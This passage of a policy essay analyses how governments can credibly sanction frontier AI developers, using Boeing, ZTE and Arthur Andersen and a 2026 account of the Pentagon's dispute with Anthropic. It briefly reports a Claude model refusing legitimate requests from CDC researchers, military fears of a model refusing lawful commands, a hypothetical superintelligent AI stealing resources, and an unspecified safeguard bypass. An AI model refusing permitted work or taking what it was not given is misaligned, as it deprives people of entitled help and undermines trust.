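A ban also sends customers to foreign suppliers. In early 2025, CSIS judged that China's Huawei was at least one or two generations behind in both chip performance and manufacturing capacity. That judgement is now almost two years old, and every buyer barred by American rules gives Huawei and other suppliers more reason to invest. CSIS also thought that countries in the middle group might together build a less advanced alternative to American technology. A developer that could switch to a foreign supplier would lose only the difference in cost and quality,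 not its whole supply.

More efficient algorithms reduce the amount of compute that a developer needs. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American export limits pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient. They cite DeepSeek, which matched leading models at a fraction of the cost, partly by using only some of a model's components for each piece of text. High energy bills also encourage efficiency, so the limits may not be the only cause. Bornstein and Bedi see this efficiency as a success, but it would be a problem for a regulator relying on a compute cap.

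If the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every year, a model that takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations today would take 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> in three years, well below a cap that had stayed at 10<sup>27</sup>. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. The panel could keep the cap up to date, but many more companies could then afford enough compute to break it, and each violation would need fewer chips and be harder to detect.

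## Testing whether a sanction against an indispensable developer is credible

A government may have proof that a developer skipped its safety tests and still decide not to punish it. If the armed forces and public hospitals rely on the developer's models, a ban would hurt them as well. A sanction is *credible* if the government would still want to impose it after a violation. A developer that expects the government to back down will discount the threat, however large the maximum fine.

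### When punishing is worth the cost

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the problem as a simple game. A superintelligent AI needs zinc that belongs to people, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, the people can accept the loss, or they can spend resources to take the zinc back and punish the AI. They will punish it only if that leaves them better off than accepting the loss. The AI can predict this, so it steals whenever they would be better off accepting the loss.

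The same reasoning applies to a government and an AI developer, with two changes. The players in Thompson's game meet only once, whereas a government that punishes one developer also gives the others a reason to comply. And by the time a government acts, some of the harm has usually happened already, so punishment can prevent only the rest. The government will therefore punish if

harm it can still prevent + value of future deterrence > cost of punishing

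Suppose the invented developer has released its untested model. Withdrawing the model for three months would prevent $300 million of expected harm and deter future violations worth $500 million to the public, but agencies and other customers would lose $2 billion. The $2 billion loss exceeds the $800 million benefit, so the government's threat to withdraw the model isn't credible. If the model turned out to be helping people make weapons, and withdrawing it would prevent $10 billion of harm, the threat would be credible.

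A fine doesn't interrupt anyone's service. It might have the same $500 million deterrent value as a ban but cost the government only $20 million in staff and lawyers. A government that counted the fine as income would have even more reason to punish. The threat of a fine is therefore usually more believable than that of a ban, unless the developer can make the fine harm the government in some other way.

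### Where the cost comes from

A developer becomes indispensable most directly when agencies depend on its models. An agency that lost a model it used for cyber defence would have to find a replacement, check that it was secure and rebuild its systems around it. Its defences might be weaker in the meantime.

A government may also worry about falling behind a rival state. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* put the American lead over Chinese developers at about seven months in early 2026. Suspending the leading American developer for six months could use up much of that lead, though its American competitors would keep working.

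jhallard, who worked for a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, also traces how jobs and investment could suffer. If investors think the government may take control of a developer, they will pay less for its shares. The developer then struggles to raise the money it has promised to cloud companies for computing power. Those companies are so important to the economy that the government may end up rescuing the developer it was trying to discipline.

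The developer's ability to move makes a sanction more damaging. Data centres can't easily leave the country, but researchers can, and California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so they can also join a competitor at will. Many senior researchers are rich enough to resign on principle. In jhallard's scenario, three or four important people leave within a month, and the reorganisation that follows slows the whole company.

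In this thought experiment, a government forces a developer to remove safety restrictions from a model, which would give safety researchers a strong reason to quit. A fine for skipping safety tests might give them a reason to stay, so a regulator shouldn't assume that every sanction would make them leave in large numbers.

If the developer is foreign, its home government may retaliate with tariffs or export limits. A European regulator that fines an American developer has to consider what the US government might do to European companies outside the AI industry.

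Some of the drawbacks of sanctioning a developer may shrink. jhallard points out that developers are trying to automate their own research, which could leave them dependent on a few executives instead of hundreds of researchers, and that governments have long pressured executives. But better automation could also make the developer's models harder for agencies to replace, so its strategic leverage might not fall overall.

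### What doubt does to the expected penalty

Suppose the developer knows that deterrence is worth $500 million to the government but doesn't know what imposing a fine would cost the government, including lost investment and retaliation. The developer thinks any cost between zero and $2 billion is equally likely. The government would impose the fine only if the cost were below $500 million, so the developer expects a one-in-four chance of being fined for a proven violation.

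The regulator can establish one violation in five, so the expected penalty was $240 million when punishment was certain to follow. Now that punishment is uncertain, the expected penalty falls to $60 million. The developer still gains $940 million by skipping its tests. If 90% of false claims for a reward fail, the reward must be about $1.04 billion to offset that gain.

| Chance that the government punishes an established violation | Expected penalty | Reward needed for each developer | Cost of rewarding five |
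|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $240 million | $844 million | $4.2 billion |
| 50% | $120 million | $978 million | $4.9 billion |
| 25% | $60 million | $1.04 billion | $5.2 billion |
| 10% | $24 million | $1.08 billion | $5.4 billion |

Better detection can't fully make up for this doubt. Even if the regulator proved every violation, a one-in-four chance of punishment would limit the expected penalty to $300 million. Quadrupling the fine to $4.8 billion would restore the expected penalty to $240 million only if the government were just as willing to impose it. The government would probably be less willing, because a larger fine is more likely to frighten investors or provoke the developer's home government.

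Leverage also lets a developer bargain for a larger reward than it needs. Suppose the tests are worth $3 billion to the public, and only a developer that runs them can collect the reward. Any reward between $940 million and $3 billion leaves both sides better off than an untested launch. If they split the gain equally, the reward is $1.97 billion.

The developer might then threaten to stop serving government agencies if the talks fail. Stopping would cost the government $2 billion and the developer $400 million in lost profit. Because the government would lose more, an equal split now gives the developer a reward of $2.77 billion. That is $800 million more than it would get without the threat, for a service the agencies were already buying.

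The developer's threat also has to be credible, and carrying it out would cost the developer $400 million and might permanently end its government contracts. A government can strengthen its position by publishing a single reward for all five developers. Any concession to one would then apply to all of them, which gives officials a good reason to refuse.

### Arthur Andersen

Governments sometimes carry out a sanction that destroys a large company. In March 2002 American prosecutors charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with obstruction of justice, because staff had destroyed documents about its client Enron. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. It had employed about 85,000 people worldwide.

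The court fined the firm only $500,000. Andersen collapsed because clients left and because a convicted firm could not keep auditing public companies. In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction over faulty jury instructions, but by then little of the firm remained.

The harm from prosecuting Andersen was tolerable partly because its clients could move to four other large accounting firms. Its collapse made the threat of prosecution less credible against those four, since losing one of four would hurt clients more than losing one of five. The same could happen in frontier AI, which also has only a few companies.

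The comparison with Andersen is weaker on how a sanction harms the company. Companies paid Andersen largely for its reputation, and a charge of destroying evidence ruined that reputation. An AI developer's customers pay for a useful model and might keep paying while the developer is on trial. They may also have built the model into their own products, which makes switching developers more expensive than switching auditors.

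### Boeing

Boeing makes military aircraft as well as airliners, so the American government depends on it much more than it did on Andersen. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, because employees had misled the aviation regulator about the plane's flight-control software. The department agreed the same day to defer the prosecution.

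Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, but only $243.6 million of that was a criminal penalty, according to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021). Airlines received $1.77 billion, and $500 million went to a fund for the victims' families. Michigan Public (2021) reported that it was important for Boeing to avoid a conviction, which would bar it from future government contracts.

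That threat was weaker than it sounded. In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme, and in July Boeing agreed to plead guilty. It was soon discussing with the Pentagon how to keep its defence contracts, according to Fortune's *Boeing’s guilty plea to criminal charge means it now needs a Pentagon* (2024). The Air Force had set a precedent in 2006, when it cited a "compelling national interest" to let Boeing keep competing for contracts after an earlier admission, according to The National Interest's *Time to Break Up Boeing?*.

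A judge rejected Boeing's guilty plea in December 2024, partly because the company could have vetoed the government's choice of an independent monitor. The Justice Department then gave up on a conviction. Under its *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), signed in May, Boeing owed another $243.6 million in penalties and $444.5 million for the families. It also had to spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, but it could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

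Breaking the first agreement cost Boeing about $1.1 billion, though some of that went to its own safety programmes. A developer that studied the case might conclude that an indispensable company can break a settlement and get another one.

Boeing's importance may be only part of the explanation. The department listed improvements in compliance and the payments to families among its reasons, but not national defence. It also described the total penalty of $487.2 million as the legal maximum, so a tougher prosecutor could not have obtained a larger fine for that charge. Mark Lindquist, a lawyer for some of the families, told The Spokesman-Review that the department was trying to provide accountability without damaging Boeing's place in the economy and national security. Scott Hamilton, an aviation analyst, thought even a conviction would not affect the company's government contracts, in which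 case Boeing had little reason to fear losing them.

Regulators had been much tougher on the aircraft, grounding the 737 MAX for so long that Boeing had to compensate airlines for lost revenue. The grounding could prevent a third crash, while a prosecution years later could only punish the company and deter others. Similarly, a threat to withdraw an AI model while it is dangerous should be more credible than a threat to punish its developer after the danger has passed.

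Boeing is harder to replace than most AI developers. Many of a developer's customers could switch to a competitor's model within a few weeks, but an air force can't change its fleet that quickly. A military agency with a classified system built around one model would also need longer. An AI developer's researchers can also move to a competitor, unlike Boeing's factories.

### ZTE

In March 2017 the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion for illegally shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea. ZTE would owe $300 million of this only if it broke the terms within seven years. The Commerce Department's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017) also describes a seven-year ban on access to American exports, which the department suspended but could activate quickly.

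The department activated the ban on 15 April 2018. According to the Commerce Department (2018), ZTE had falsely told the government that it had disciplined or would discipline the employees responsible, and had paid them bonuses instead. Within weeks the company announced that it was shutting down, Fortune (2018) reported.

The threat had been real, but the US government didn't stick to it. The Chinese government complained that the ban could ruin a major employer, according to DGA Group (2018). In May President Trump said he had told the department to help get ZTE "back into business", as International Trade Insights (2018) reported. The two sides reached a new settlement in June, and the department lifted the ban in July, about three months after imposing it.

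ZTE still had to pay a further $1 billion, place $400 million in escrow, and replace its whole board and senior leadership. It also had to accept compliance staff chosen by the department for ten years, along with a new suspended ban. NPR (2018) reported that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross told CNBC the settlement would be a strong deterrent because it had brought the company "to its knees". Ross was defending his own deal, but those three months would have given ZTE good reason to take the new ban seriously.

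The reversal also gives other companies reason to think that a fatal sanction won't last if a powerful home government objects. A sanction that stopped short of closing ZTE might have been easier to maintain.

The main difference between ZTE and the invented developer is that ZTE needed American parts far more than the American government needed ZTE, so the pressure to relent came from outside. The closest comparison in AI is a foreign developer that can't work without American chips. The ZTE case is a poor guide to how a government would treat a developer whose models its own agencies use every day.

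### Making punishment cheaper

A government can begin with *smaller, graduated sanctions*, which reduce every part of the cost. Always imposing a $300 million fine would create the same expected penalty as imposing a $1.2 billion fine one time in four. The government could follow the fine with a bar on new customers, then withdraw the model from everyone except essential users. But the developer may win the customers it wants before the sanctions become serious, and an expected penalty of $60 million is still far too small to offset a $1 billion gain. The approach suits violations that continue for months better than a single early launch.

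*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes graduated controls based on bank regulation, which makes riskier banks hold more capital. One measure multiplies a model's training compute by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how widely it is used. If a model took 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train and scores 0.5 for independence and 0.4 for use, the result is 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Lowering the use score to 0.2 would reduce the result to 10<sup>26</sup>.

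A higher result would bring stricter controls, such as more audits, less network access or slower deployment, so a regulator could respond to a problem without switching the model off. But the scores are estimates, and a developer would have reason to understate them. Mehta also designed the system for models that developers use internally, and it would start as a voluntary pilot.

*Penalties on executives* do less harm to those who depend on the developer, because its service keeps running. ZTE, for example, resumed operations under new leaders. But it is difficult to reach the people who made the decision. The 2021 agreement with Boeing left its employees open to prosecution, but a jury acquitted a technical pilot who had helped to test the 737 MAX. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), his main defence was that he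 was a scapegoat for a wider failure in the company. Removing a popular founder could also drive away the researchers the government hoped to keep.

A *second supplier* reduces dependence more directly, because agencies can switch when the government punishes the first. Suppose a tested backup halved the highest cost the developer could imagine, from $2 billion to $1 billion. The chance of punishment would rise from 25% to 50%, and the reward needed would fall by about $67 million per launch. If the same reduction applied to all five developers, it would save about $333 million. A backup that costs more would need another justification, such as protection against outages.

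The second supplier may be behind the frontier, and it may break the same rule. jhallard also warns that if a government keeps favouring a willing but weaker developer, competition may fade and progress may slow. Splitting contracts between two strong developers from the start would avoid some of these problems, if their prices and security were acceptable.

Under *supervised continuity of service*, an administrator would keep the existing models running for hospitals and agencies while the developer lost its profits from them and couldn't launch new ones. Banks already prepare "living wills", plans for how they could fail without bringing down the financial system, and a frontier developer could prepare something similar. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes a more drastic version, in which the two companies would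 become public national laboratories if they failed financially. The proposal is a response to financial failure, not a punishment, but the government would also have to run the models.

An administrator can keep a frontier model available but can't force researchers to stay and improve it, and frontier models lose much of their value within months as newer ones appear. The arrangement would give essential users time to move to another supplier, but a government shouldn't expect to run a frontier developer this way for years.

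*Joint action by several countries* makes it harder for the developer to escape by moving. If Europe alone withdrew the invented developer's model, the developer would keep three-quarters of its profit, but if its other main markets did the same, it would have few places left to sell. Acting together also makes it harder for the developer's home government to retaliate against one country. But countries take time to agree, and each could gain by quietly welcoming a developer the others had punished. A rival state outside the group would gain too, so joint action reduces the fear of losing ground to that state only if it also takes part.

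### Making it harder to back down

A government can also decide in advance when it will punish. Such *automatic triggers* make a sanction politically easier to start and leave the developer less time to lobby, though they don't reduce the damage the sanction does. Mehta proposes tightening controls whenever a test for dangerous capabilities crosses a threshold announced beforehand.

ZTE's suspended ban was partly a trigger of this kind, though an official still had to activate it. The government lifted the ban three months later, so preparing a sanction in advance doesn't prevent a government from cancelling it. The $400 million that ZTE put in escrow is probably a better model. Keeping money that a developer has already handed over is easier than collecting a fine, and it doesn't interrupt any service.

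An automatic sanction can also be triggered by mistake, and the less discretion officials have, the longer the mistake may take to correct. A government could deal with this by making the first automatic step small and reversible, and requiring a hearing before anything more severe.

Leaving sanctions to courts and independent agencies reduces the influence of worries about jobs, investment and the next election. But Boeing's case shows that this may help little if politicians or prosecutors still control whether a case goes ahead. In November 2025 the judge wrote that the new agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". He also called the Justice Department's claim that it might lose at trial "unserious", because Boeing had already admitted every element of the offence. He dismissed the case anyway, because the law did not let him substitute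 his judgement for the prosecutor's.

The victims' families appealed. The Fifth Circuit ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal, and that the families' challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing had since broken it. In 2023 the same court had called a challenge to that agreement premature. The families' lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that his clients had been too early and then too late. The ruling became final in June 2026, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

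For an AI law, this suggests giving an independent agency the power to open a case and requiring a court to approve any settlement on its merits. The agency would know less than the government about military needs, so it might impose a sanction that seriously damaged national security. The government could have a right to object on those grounds, as long as it had to give its reasons to the court. The agency's independence also may not last. Mehta notes that American regulators tightened their system for designating important financial institutions in 2023 and proposed to undo part of the change in 2026.

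### When the government is too strong

Each of these remedies makes it easier to punish a developer, including one that has done nothing wrong. A government that controls permits, visas, contracts and the supply of chips can hurt a developer without proving a violation. jhallard describes how such a government could send chips to cooperative developers, speed up their employees' visas and write rules that burden their competitors. Developers might then put more effort into pleasing officials than into making their models safe.

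Arbitrary punishment also weakens deterrence. If the government never fines a developer it likes, and fines one it dislikes just as often whether or not it runs the required tests, neither has a financial reason to follow the rule, and the disliked developer has a good reason to leave.

In theory, a patient government would restrain itself. Thompson adapts older economic models of predatory rulers, in which a ruler that seizes everything today has less to take tomorrow. Let S be what the ruler gains by seizing everything now, *s* what it can take in each later year, and T what it could take every year by being moderate. The ruler chooses moderation if

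δ(S − *s*) ≥ S − T

where δ measures how much it values next year's gains compared with this year's. If S is 10, *s* is 1 and T is 4, δ must be at least two-thirds. A government facing an election in six months might care less about the future than that.

Thompson's models also show a benefit of being able to leave. Rulers have a reason to take less when people can move to a rival who treats them better. Being able to leave helps a developer avoid justified fines, but also unjustified ones. Joint action by every major country would remove that option, so it needs especially strong safeguards.

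The most important safeguard is that the government must prove a specific violation of a published rule before punishing anyone. The developer should be able to appeal to a court the government doesn't control, and the government should have to explain why it treated similar cases differently. An appeal does little good if the punishment is irreversible, as Andersen's was, so a regulator should hold disputed fines in escrow and reserve permanent bans for cases where waiting would be more dangerous than a mistaken ban.

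These safeguards slow enforcement down and give guilty developers more opportunities to escape. Those drawbacks are acceptable for most sanctions, because a developer that expects fair treatment gains more by complying. They are harder to accept when an untested model could cause a disaster within days. In that case, a short emergency suspension followed quickly by a hearing seems better than waiting for a full trial or giving officials a permanent power to ban.

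### Checklist for a threat

A government should answer these questions before it announces a sanction. If the answers suggest that it would not impose the sanction, it should choose a smaller one that it would be willing to impose.

1. How much harm could the sanction still prevent on the day it took effect? Harm that has already happened doesn't count.
2. What would agencies, customers and suppliers each lose? An estimate that covers only the developer's losses will make the threat look more credible than it is.
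3. Could essential users switch to another model before the sanction took effect? The government should rehearse the switch, because a backup that has never run may not work.
4. How could the developer or its home government respond, and would carrying out that response cost them more than they would gain?
5. Has the government imposed a similar sanction on an equally important company, and did it keep the sanction in place?
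6. Who could cancel the sanction, and would they have to give their reasons in public?
7. After allowing for the chance that the government backs down, do the expected penalty and the reward together still offset what the developer gains by breaking the rule?
8. Would the government impose the same sanction on a developer it liked?
9. If the government turned out to be wrong, could the developer recover its money and its customers?

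## What happened when governments acted against AI developers

In 2026 the US government excluded Anthropic from military work, then restricted who could use the company's two most advanced models. OpenAI agreed to release a model first to customers the government had approved, and the EU began enforcing its AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. These cases are too few to show how developers respond in general. They are also unusual, because no regulator had shown in any of them that the developer broke a safety law.

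### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The company's terms for military users always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

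The Pentagon argued that the military should decide how to use its tools, within the law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. The dispute was therefore about restrictions in the terms of use, which Anthropic defended as safety measures. Nobody accused the company of breaking a safety law.

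On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier, and stop it from working with the military, the military's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Anthropic also stood to lose a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

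Anthropic had little power to retaliate. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, the company couldn't alter it, shut it down or see how the military used it. Anthropic could have refused to supply new models, but Amodei instead offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company's remaining options were to argue in public and go to court, and it did both.

Amodei publicly rejected the demand on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic didn't help. Hegseth then announced that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

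The formal designations of 3 March were much narrower than the announcements, covering the Pentagon's own supply chain instead of everything its suppliers did. But the announcements had already done damage. Several agencies had cut off Claude within hours, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

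Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The estimated drop in total revenue is at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. Anthropic had reason to choose a high estimate because it was asking for an injunction, but the government didn't offer evidence against the estimate.

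The government still needed Anthropic after carrying out its threat. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the talks, called the company an unacceptable security threat in a memo dated 2 March. Two days later he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. The Pentagon also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

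### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different statutes, so the company brought two cases on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and permanently blocked most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising them publicly, and had denied it a chance to respond before they acted.

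Lin's main evidence was what the officials had said and when they had said it. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had increased when Anthropic became more hostile in the press. The government had also retreated from the memo's main technical claim, that Anthropic might use a backdoor to interfere with Claude during an operation. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

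The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, deferred more to the military. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

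Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon feared people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority considered this fear reasonable, and its security argument didn't depend on a backdoor. Its reasons included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms.

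The California record makes both examples look weaker. The ordinary commercial version of Claude had refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had raised questions about one military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Still, a model that refuses a lawful command in battle could cause deaths even if its developer meant no harm, and testing beforehand might not reveal every refusal.

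The two rulings partly reflect different laws. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The D.C. Circuit therefore didn't have to treat Anthropic as a saboteur. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with that reading, writing that the law doesn't count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

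The courts disagreed about the government's motive, and the difference between the statutes doesn't explain why. On the same facts, Lin found that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because the company refused a contract term. If Lin was right, a developer could refuse a similar demand fairly safely by keeping quiet about it. If the D.C. Circuit was right, a developer could speak freely but would have to accept the term to avoid similar action.

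Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of essential military AI creates dangerous uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker one for Hegseth's attempt to stop defence contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

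The government's treatment of OpenAI supports the complaint that the sanction was arbitrary. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its Pentagon contracts also forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contracts may differ in ways the public can't see. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, so he at least thought they gave the Pentagon more freedom. But if the limits are as similar as OpenAI's statement suggests, the government excluded Anthropic over limits it accepted from OpenAI.

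The case was still open in late November 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected the full court to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

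The California injunction protected Anthropic from the wider ban, but the other designation still let the Pentagon order contractors to remove Claude from its projects. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to put contractors that rely on Claude at risk.

### What the ultimatum did to Anthropic's choice

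The threat of losing billions of dollars didn't make Anthropic give up the two restrictions. Amodei had told the Pentagon that removing them would contradict the company's founding purpose. A regulator that counted only the company's financial gain from refusing would have set the penalty too low, perhaps far too low. Some of the value of refusing might still have been commercial, because customers and employees may prefer a developer that keeps its promises.

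Accepting the terms might not have spared Anthropic the sanctions either. Government lawyers later argued that the company might secretly alter a model to reflect its own moral judgements, whatever its contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have escaped the sanctions just by agreeing on 27 February. If she was right, the threat of sanctions gave the company no financial reason to agree.

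Hegseth's ultimatum included a promise that Anthropic would avoid the designation if it agreed, and the company may have believed him. Its refusal is therefore some evidence that it valued the restrictions more than the business it expected to lose. A regulator can't infer from the refusal whether Anthropic would skip a safety test to beat a rival to market, or how large a fine would stop it.

The designation also didn't stop Anthropic from going public. The company began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion from investors, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The next day Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Investors had known about the designation for months and bought the shares anyway. They might have been less willing to buy if the California court hadn't already blocked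 the wider ban.

### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's next action against Anthropic took effect within about a day. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, the company received a letter ordering it to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

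The legal basis was export control, which the government also uses to limit sales of advanced chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

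Anthropic could have sued, but continuing to serve foreign users during the lawsuit would have been risky because breaking export controls can be a crime. It could also have tried to separate foreign users from Americans, but developers don't normally need to know their customers' nationality, and many of Anthropic's customers were businesses with employees from several countries.

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the government hadn't ordered a general shutdown. In its statement, Anthropic gave compliance as its only reason for going further than the order required. Whatever the motive, the choice made the order more harmful to the government, because American customers lost the models too. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began to return in July.

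The security case for the order is fairly strong in principle. Anthropic understood that the government thought it had learned of a bypass method, presumably a way around a model's safeguards. If a foreign attacker could use that method to make an advanced model find and exploit flaws in American computer systems, the damage might happen within days. A hearing could come too late, and a fine would not stop an attacker who already had access.

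But Anthropic also complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Without them, a developer can't fix the problem quickly, and a court can't easily judge whether the order was proportionate. Excluding people by nationality also seems strange if the concern is a method anyone could use. An American criminal could exploit the same weakness, while the foreign employees who lost access might have been helping to repair it. The government may have had secret evidence of a foreign threat that would answer this objection.

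In February Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand that it sign a contract, which it was legally free to decline. In June it obeyed a Commerce Department order that purported to be legally binding. This doesn't mean the company had become more frightened of the government. Developers may respond very differently to a proposed contract and a legal order, so a regulator shouldn't use the outcome of a contract dispute to predict whether a developer will obey a binding rule.

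The June order doesn't show whether access restrictions encourage safety work, because the government didn't announce any rule that Anthropic had broken. The company could have run years of safety tests and still received the order. Other developers could have learned from the episode only if the government had explained how Anthropic could have avoided it.

### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI agreed that summer to release a model first to customers the government had approved. The agreement gave the government a say in who could use a powerful new model, a version of what it had ordered from Anthropic. OpenAI could have refused, but any developer in its position had to consider that the government might issue an order instead. Anthropic's treatment may have influenced OpenAI's decision, but the overlap in time between the two companies' dealings with the government isn't enough to show that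 it did.

A staged release can cost a developer much less than a full delay. Suppose the government asked the invented developer to sell its new model only to approved customers for one month, and those customers would normally bring in half of the model's profit. The month would cost the developer about $158 million, compared with $317 million if it couldn't sell the model at all. It would also keep some customers it might otherwise lose to a rival.

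The security case is similar to the one for the June order. Approved customers, such as companies that defend computer networks, can use a model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get access to it. The arrangement also resembles the limited trial that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend before a full release. But customers chosen for being trustworthy won't reveal much about how criminals would misuse the model, so the trial's results may be reassuring only because of who took part.

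Critics object that officials could reward friendly companies with early access. If the hypothetical developer's model improved its customers' products, an approved customer would gain a month's lead over competitors the government left off the list. A government could reduce this problem by publishing its criteria and letting rejected customers appeal.

OpenAI's agreement shows that a large developer will sometimes accept a restriction on a launch without a long court battle. It is weak evidence of whether the company would accept a costly safety test, because limiting the first customers to a trusted group may also have suited OpenAI. The company has publicly supported federal testing of advanced models, annual independent audits and effective shutdown controls, according to Broadband Breakfast, so some of what the government wanted may have been close to OpenAI's own plans.

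On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, in a case closer to the invented developer's problem. The company called the suit unfair. At the start of December it was too early to know whether the state could prove its claims or whether OpenAI would change how it tests.

### Europe's first enforcement steps

The EU has chosen a slower approach. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, and on 29 August it sent its first binding requests for information. It asked for evidence of how providers were meeting duties that had applied for a year. The main penalty they faced was a fine, which Article 101 allows for refusing to supply information, giving misleading answers or breaching the duties themselves.

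A provider could answer a request fully, argue that it went too far, drag out the process or appeal any fine. It could also ask its home government for help, though this is mainly an option for American companies, because the US president has been willing to threaten the EU.

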